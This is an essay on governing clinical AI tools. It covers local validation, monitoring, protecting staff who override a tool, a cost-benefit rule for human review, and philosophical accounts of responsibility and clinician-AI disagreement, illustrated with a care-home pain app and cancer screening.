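In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. They recommend that health care organisations set up formal governance, tell patients about AI where appropriate, protect data, assess risks and bias, train staff, monitor tools in use and report safety problems confidentially. These recommendations are sensible, but some are much better supported by evidence than others.

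Some of the best evidence for testing a tool on an organisation's own patients comes from Wong and colleagues (2021). They tested a widely used sepsis model, made by the software company Epic, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It was also much less accurate than Epic had reported, so a hospital that relied on the company's figures would have expected its nurses to trust the model more than they should. Yet in a 2023 survey of American hospitals, published by Nong and colleagues in Health Affairs, only 61% of those that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

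A tool's accuracy can also change. When Covid-19 patients filled the University of Michigan's hospital in April 2020, the sepsis model began to raise false alerts, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI switched it off. This shows why tools need monitoring and why each needs a named owner with the power to stop it. If only nurses notice a fault and they can't switch the tool off, they will have to work around it on every shift. No trial seems to have compared hospitals with and without named owners, but naming one costs little and gives families and staff someone to ask.

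A care home could test its pain app by having an experienced nurse independently assess 200 residents, including some who have just fallen, and comparing her findings with the app's scores. The home might find that the app works well for calm residents but misses one serious injury in four after a fall. The owner could then require an examination for every resident who falls, whatever the score. The home would be using its control over the ward to prevent the error, instead of leaving each nurse to discover it.

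There is less direct evidence for protecting staff who override a tool. The warfarin trial shows that making overrides difficult can delay needed treatment, but not that protecting staff who override improves patients' health. A sensible policy would protect any override made in good faith, even if it turns out to be wrong, and still hold staff accountable for carelessness. Employers would also have to stop judging staff by whether they agree with the tool. Double reading and reminders at the moment of disagreement could help staff use this freedom well, though both need testing in ordinary practice.

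Managers can use logs to support staff's judgement or to enforce obedience. NaviHealth had case managers record every conversation with patients and nursing homes, and managers audited the records to keep discharges on schedule. A care home could instead record what the nurse thought before she saw the score, what the app showed, what she did and what happened to the resident. It should review a sample of the scores that staff accepted as well as those they overrode. If nurses override 50 low scores in a year and find a treatable cause of pain in 20 cases, a manager who looks only at the overrides might complain that 30 were unnecessary. If she also checked 50 similar residents whose low scores staff had accepted and found 15 in pain, she would conclude that her nurses override the app too rarely.

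Incident reports are useful but catch only a fraction of the harm. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often did not realise they should report an event. Errors by a tool are probably even easier to miss, because a score that is wrongly low looks like a correct one unless someone questions it. The home would learn of its resident's fracture only when someone examined his hip, and might then record a missed injury without mentioning the app. If the reporting form included a question about whether a tool contributed to the assessment, the home and the app's maker would have a better chance of noticing similar errors.

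## When is delegating an assessment justified?

A care home that tests its pain app, makes someone responsible for it and protects nurses who override it still has to decide how much of the assessment to hand over. One simple answer is to rely on the app or the nurse, whichever is more accurate. If the app is right more often than the nurse, a nurse who overrides it whenever their assessments differ will on average do residents more harm than good.

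### The argument from accuracy

Software can already be far more accurate than doctors at some diagnostic tasks. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science* in October. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, and physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

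Those gaps leave a doctor little room to improve on the system. Suppose both worked through the same 100 hard cases and did as well as in the study. The system would be wrong in 17, so the doctor could correct at most 17. Even if she was right in all of those, she would be wrong in 64 others that the system got right.

In a simulated case, though, the facts are available to anyone who asks, whereas on a ward someone has to notice that a resident is restless or find out that he fell. A hospital would also send many of the hardest cases to specialists. The study measured how often the system reached the right diagnosis, not whether real patients got better when doctors followed its advice.

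The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, with no increase in false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance, so it isn't yet clear how many women benefited from the extra detections.

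In the Swedish trial, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The screening programme therefore delegated the decision about how to allocate radiologists' time, but a radiologist still read every scan. Neither study tested what happens when a hospital forbids its doctors to overrule the software.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* argues that, with some exceptions, nobody should use automated tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans in the relevant domain. The reason is automation bias, which means an organisation can't count on its staff to catch a tool's mistakes.

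### When does human review pay?

A person who reviews a tool's readings will correct some errors and introduce others. The following rule, with invented numbers, compares the two:

Benefit = qcL − (1 − q)oL − k

Here q is the chance that the tool is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong reading, and o is the chance that she overturns a correct one. L is the loss from an error, and k is the cost of the review.

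Suppose the tool misreads 10% of patients' cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors. Each error does 100 units of harm, and the time spent on each review counts as 1 unit. Review then prevents 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of harm per case. If the reviewer also overturns 5% of the correct readings, she causes 0.90 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units of harm. After subtracting 1 unit for her time, the net benefit is −0.5, so it would be better overall to skip the review. If she overturns only 2% of the correct readings, she causes 1.8 units of harm and the net benefit is +2.2.

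| Situation | q | c | o | Benefit per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who overturns too much | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| More careful reviewer | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | +2.2 |
| Careful reviewer, better tool | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −2.0 |
| Careful reviewer, doubtful cases only | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.02 | +17.8 |

The third row illustrates the argument from accuracy. When the tool is wrong in only 2% of cases, even a careful reviewer does more harm than good, because she has few errors to correct and many correct readings she might wrongly change. But the last row shows how much good she can do if she receives only the cases in which the tool is likely to be wrong.

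The rule assumes that overturning a correct reading does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place. This is roughly true when the reviewer of a scan dismisses a real cancer, but false when a nurse doubts a low pain score, because at worst she usually examines a comfortable man. If that harm is counted as 5 instead of 100, even the reviewer who overturns 5% of correct readings produces a benefit of about +3.8. Overriding a tool should therefore be easier when the override adds care than when it withholds care.

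A training exercise that mixes planted errors with correct scores can measure both c, the share of wrong scores that nurses question, and o, the share of correct scores they question. If nurses question 10 of 20 wrong scores and 4 of 200 correct ones, c is 0.5 and o is 0.02. Without the correct scores, the exercise could not distinguish a nurse who questions every score from one who questions only the wrong ones.

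### Errors in one group and lost skills

An average error rate can hide a group for whom the tool works badly. Suppose an app has an overall error rate of 10%, but is wrong for 55% of the one in ten residents whose faces show little pain and for 5% of the rest. With the careful reviewer, review is very valuable for the small group (+25.6 per case) and slightly wasteful for the others (−0.4). The home should concentrate review on the small group, but it first has to know who belongs to it. The nurses must also be able to see what the app misses. If they too judge pain mainly by faces, c could be close to zero for the residents who most need the review.

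Adding up errors also ignores who suffers them. A tool could reduce the total by greatly helping the majority while slightly harming a minority. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* proposes a broader test, the "division of labour standard", under which clinicians and algorithms should divide tasks in a way that produces the best health outcomes. These outcomes include patients' total welfare, their satisfaction, and fairness across groups. This is a better test than average accuracy, although someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

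The reviewer's skill can also change. If nurses lose practice and correct only 20% of the app's errors instead of half, the benefit of careful review falls from +2.2 to −0.8. A manager who looked only at the new figures would conclude that review was pointless and stop it, although the home's reliance on the app had caused the decline. She would then have nobody to catch the errors if an update made the app worse. From the start, the calculation should include the time nurses need to practice regularly without the app.

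### Why someone has to remain responsible

Two hospital wards could make the same number of errors, but perhaps only one has someone who can explain an error to the family. Philosophers wrote about this problem long before hospitals had accurate AI.

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in 1992 that computers cannot be moral agents and that designers should not present them as if they were (reprinted in Weckert, *Computer Ethics*, 2007). In their example, if a boulder kills a hiker because the ground shifted, nobody is to blame, but if someone pushed it to kill him, that person is. They conclude that only a being with beliefs, desires and intentions can be morally responsible. To show that computers have none of these, they borrow an argument from the philosopher John Searle. Someone who knows no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and a computer likewise follows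 rules without understanding anything.

Friedman and Kahn's medical example is APACHE, a computer model for intensive care, which they describe as determining when to withdraw life support. Hospitals did not yet use it for this purpose. If APACHE turned off life support itself, it would seem to the family that a machine had decided to end a life, and the staff could distance themselves from the decision. Some of the researchers behind APACHE wanted it only to advise doctors, but Friedman and Kahn feared that its advice could become the decision in practice. As staff came to trust APACHE, its recommendations would gain authority, until a doctor who challenged one seemed to be challenging the whole profession.

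They recommend involving future users in a tool's design, so that those users see themselves as responsible for how it works. They also want designers to avoid interfaces that imitate a person. A chatbot that discusses a diagnosis in the first person is such an interface.

Searle's argument remains controversial, but the case for keeping a person responsible doesn't depend on it. Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, leaves open whether a machine could ever be a moral agent, and thinks that ruling it out just because machines aren't made of flesh would be akin to racism. He holds that being accountable means being able to give reasons, weigh other people's reasons, apologise and make amends. A pain app cannot do these things for the resident's family.

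Kuflik asks how much people can responsibly hand over to a computer without keeping the job of overseeing it. If an autopilot flies more safely than human pilots, a pilot should not overrule it just because he thinks he can save 5% of the fuel. But he should take over if the plane is heading into a mountain, because a machine that is more reliable overall can be less reliable in situations that people easily recognise. By the same reasoning, the nurse should accept a low score for a calm resident but overrule a low score for a restless man who has just fallen.

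Kuflik allows that in rare cases it may be right to give up even this emergency override. But he holds that people may never give up the power to review a machine's performance and take the task away from it. If they were competent to delegate the task, they are also responsible for checking whether delegating it was a mistake. He compares delegation to trusting a doctor, which is reasonable until the doctor turns up drunk or prescribes something bizarre.

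The philosopher James Moor called the rule that computers should never make decisions humans can't override a "dubious maxim." Kuflik doubts that he and Moor really disagree, because Moor also thought people had a continuing duty to ask whether the computer was competent and what values it served. On both views, a care home could let an app work without a nurse checking each reading, as long as the home kept checking the app. Managers are responsible for reviewing the app's record, and telling nurses to be careful does not fulfil that responsibility.

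### What makes human control meaningful?

A person who can stop a machine may still have little control over what it does. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed their account of "meaningful human control" in response to autonomous weapons, where a soldier might only press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It therefore gave the right answers until it was shown a husky in the snow. A pain app would similarly fail the tracking condition if it responded to how much a resident's face moves rather than to whether the resident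 is in pain.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and realises that others may hold her responsible for its effects. On the dementia ward, the maker's engineers may know that the app is unreliable after a fall but assume that nurses make the decisions. The nurses may know that they are responsible but think the app is better than it is. Nobody would then meet the condition, even though a person handled every reading.

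This account identifies the fault better than a rule that a human must be in the loop, and it suggests combining the engineers' knowledge and the nurses' sense of responsibility in one person as a remedy. But it does not settle whether the system serves a good purpose, since an insurer could have excellent control over a program that sends patients home too early.

### When the clinician and the tool disagree

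A doctor can't use any of these accounts to decide what to do when she thinks a mole is harmless but the software classifies it as cancer. *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) compares such a case, in which the dermatologist and the algorithm are about equally confident, to a disagreement between two equally competent experts. Two dermatologists could explain their reasoning to each other, but the doctor does not know how the algorithm reached its answer, so she can't tell how much weight to give it.

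Grote and Berens suggest that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because its developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts. That is a good reason only if those experts did not share a blind spot. Grote and Berens also discuss how algorithms in health care might affect patients' freedom to choose, fairness and moral responsibility, so they are not simply in favour of deference.

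Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that software can give a second opinion in the full sense. When two doctors disagree, they exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they find that they need more evidence. Software doesn't respond to a doctor's reasons and cannot share responsibility for the outcome. In their example, a doctor asks an excellent colleague for a second opinion, and he disagrees with her but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think she should not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

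They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes her own diagnosis, and the AI checks it. She can go ahead if the AI agrees, but must ask another doctor if it contradicts her. This avoids the need for a human second opinion in the many cases where doctor and AI agree.

The rule catches an error only if the doctor and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose each judges whether patients are in pain and is wrong about 10 in every 100. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree about 18 of those patients and are both wrong about one. If they make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, and nobody rechecks the 10 they both get wrong. In a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand question their assumption that a doctor has more to justify when the AI contradicts her than when it agrees. The problem in the hip case was agreement, since the nurse accepted the score and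 nobody else saw it.

It also matters whether doctors make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel concede that doctors may look at the AI's diagnosis first and construct their own to fit it. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. They expect doctors who keep making the first diagnosis to keep their skills, and they worry more about over-reliance than about loss of skills.

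Language models have weakened part of their argument, because they can give reasons for a diagnosis and revise it when a doctor argues with them. But those reasons may not be what led to the model's answer and, like the citations in Chanda and colleagues' study, may make a wrong answer look well supported. The model also still can't share responsibility with the doctor.

In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians who consulted AI about suspected skin cancer treated it as an expert, some as a peer and some as a less expert colleague. Which view is right may well depend on the task, and a doctor needs to know how the AI has performed on similar patients to judge.

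### Disagreements that accuracy cannot settle

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) think it is a mistake to settle every disagreement by the same rule. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The patient is stable and afraid of bleeding, and Dr Parker would rather monitor the clot closely without treating it. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter.

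Dr Parker would set aside what the patient had told her if she deferred to the software, but she might ignore a danger she had underestimated if she overruled it. A second doctor could arrive too late, since the treatment works only if given promptly, and might recommend something different from both. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker could take the disagreement as a reason to reconsider, and perhaps choose a short course of blood thinners. They also warn that overruling a machine is not automatically the safe choice. At the Alton Towers theme park, staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people.

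They add that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. That objection is weaker after Microsoft's results, but their example of Dr Parker doesn't depend on it. Dr Parker and the software both detect a clot, but their recommendations on whether to treat it differ. That decision depends on how bad a bleed would be compared with a larger clot, and the patient has a say in that. A hospital could delegate the assessment of the scan entirely and still have to make the treatment decision with the patient.

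However, a doctor needs a reason to compromise between her own judgment and the software's recommendation. A short course of treatment isn't right just because it lies between the two proposals, and a doctor who always compromises will be partly wrong whenever one of the proposals was right. Disagreement is useful only if it leads her to look for new information, such as a bleeding risk missing from the software's data.

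### The person under assessment

The discussion so far has focused on the doctor or nurse and treated the patient as someone to whom errors happen. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises work on human oversight for this focus, since it usually considers only whether the professional using the tool exercises sound judgement. Ji thinks it should also consider whether the person subject to that judgement can understand, question and change it.

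Ji mainly discusses decisions that shape a whole life, such as choosing a career, and mentions physicians only in passing, but the argument also applies to pain. A patient like Kathryn would be powerless if nobody told her she had an opioid risk score, even if an excellent reviewer checked every score. Ji also thinks that a right to challenge a decision often comes too late, because an institution has already settled which outcome people should want. A care home that uses a pain app may start to treat a low score as the aim of care, even when a resident would rather bear some pain and be awake for his daughter's visit.

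Asking for a patient's consent is one way to involve her in the decision. She may reasonably prefer a human assessment even if it is less accurate, just as she may refuse an operation that would probably help her. Her choice means little if the clinic offers no alternative or mentions the tool only in a long form. And her consent doesn't excuse a clinic that uses a tool it knows to be bad. For a resident with advanced dementia, someone who knows him must be able to ask what the tool does and insist on an examination.

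A separate problem arises when a tool's output conflicts with the patient's own account. *Artificial intelligence for good health*, a review of the ethics literature, lists this among its dilemmas. Kuflik gives an extreme example from the Therac-25 accidents. A 66-year-old man in Texas cried out in agony as the machine gave him a fatal overdose of radiation, and a technician denied that it could have burned him. The patient's reaction was excellent evidence that the machine had failed. A reviewer who considers only the tool's output would ignore such evidence and may also commit an epistemic injustice.

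Part of an assessment's value may lie in the attention it gives the person being assessed. Kuflik imagines a program that chooses and orders perfect birthday presents, and notes that it would miss much of the point of giving them. Similarly, a nurse who sits down with a frightened man to find out where it hurts is already caring for him. This is a reason to ask what staff will do with the time an app saves, though not a reason to keep an inaccurate method. If the home uses that time to give each nurse more residents, the residents lose some of this attention, which accuracy figures don't measure.

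### Three cases compared

The accounts agree more about some assessments than others. The table shows how each account applies to a patient who can describe her pain, a resident who cannot, and a scan that screens for cancer.

| Account | Pain, patient can speak | Pain, patient cannot speak | Screening scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Kahn | A score must not gain authority over the clinician's judgement | Nurses should help to design how the ward uses the app | A person decides what to do about the result |
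| Kuflik | Her protest is a reason to override | Override if he is plainly in distress; the home reviews the app | The tool may read alone if people keep reviewing its record |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The tool must respond to the reasons that matter, including hers | Someone must know when the app fails and accept responsibility | Someone must know which cancers it misses |
| Kempt and Nagel | Ask a second clinician if tool and clinician disagree | The same, if the nurse judges before she sees the score | Ask a second radiologist if tool and radiologist disagree |
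| Grote and Berens, on deferring | Weak case, since no expert knows her pain better than she does | Depends on whose judgements trained the app | Strongest case, if the tool does well on similar women |

Delegation is hardest to justify for a patient who can speak. A tool could still help her clinician notice a change or find the cause of the pain, but what she says remains the best evidence of how much she hurts. The rule of disagreement applies only when the clinician disagrees with the tool. It would protect patients like Kathryn better if they were also entitled to a second opinion when they disagree with a score.

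Without the app, a resident who cannot speak depends on whichever nurse is on duty to notice his pain, and nurses miss pain too. Delegating part of the assessment is therefore reasonable if the home has tested the app on people like him. The calculation and Kuflik's account both imply that staff can rely on a low score when a resident is calm, but should examine him when he has fallen or is visibly distressed.

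A screening scan is the easiest assessment to delegate. The woman usually has no symptoms to report, so relying on the tool doesn't mean discounting her account. Biopsies and later diagnoses also reveal many of the tool's mistakes, so a screening programme can measure its error rate and the maker can accept liability for those errors. That doesn't yet justify removing the radiologist. The Swedish programme kept at least one human reader for every scan, so a programme would need a new trial before letting the AI clear low-risk scans alone. It would also have to tell women that no person had looked at their scan, and name someone to answer to them if the AI missed a cancer.
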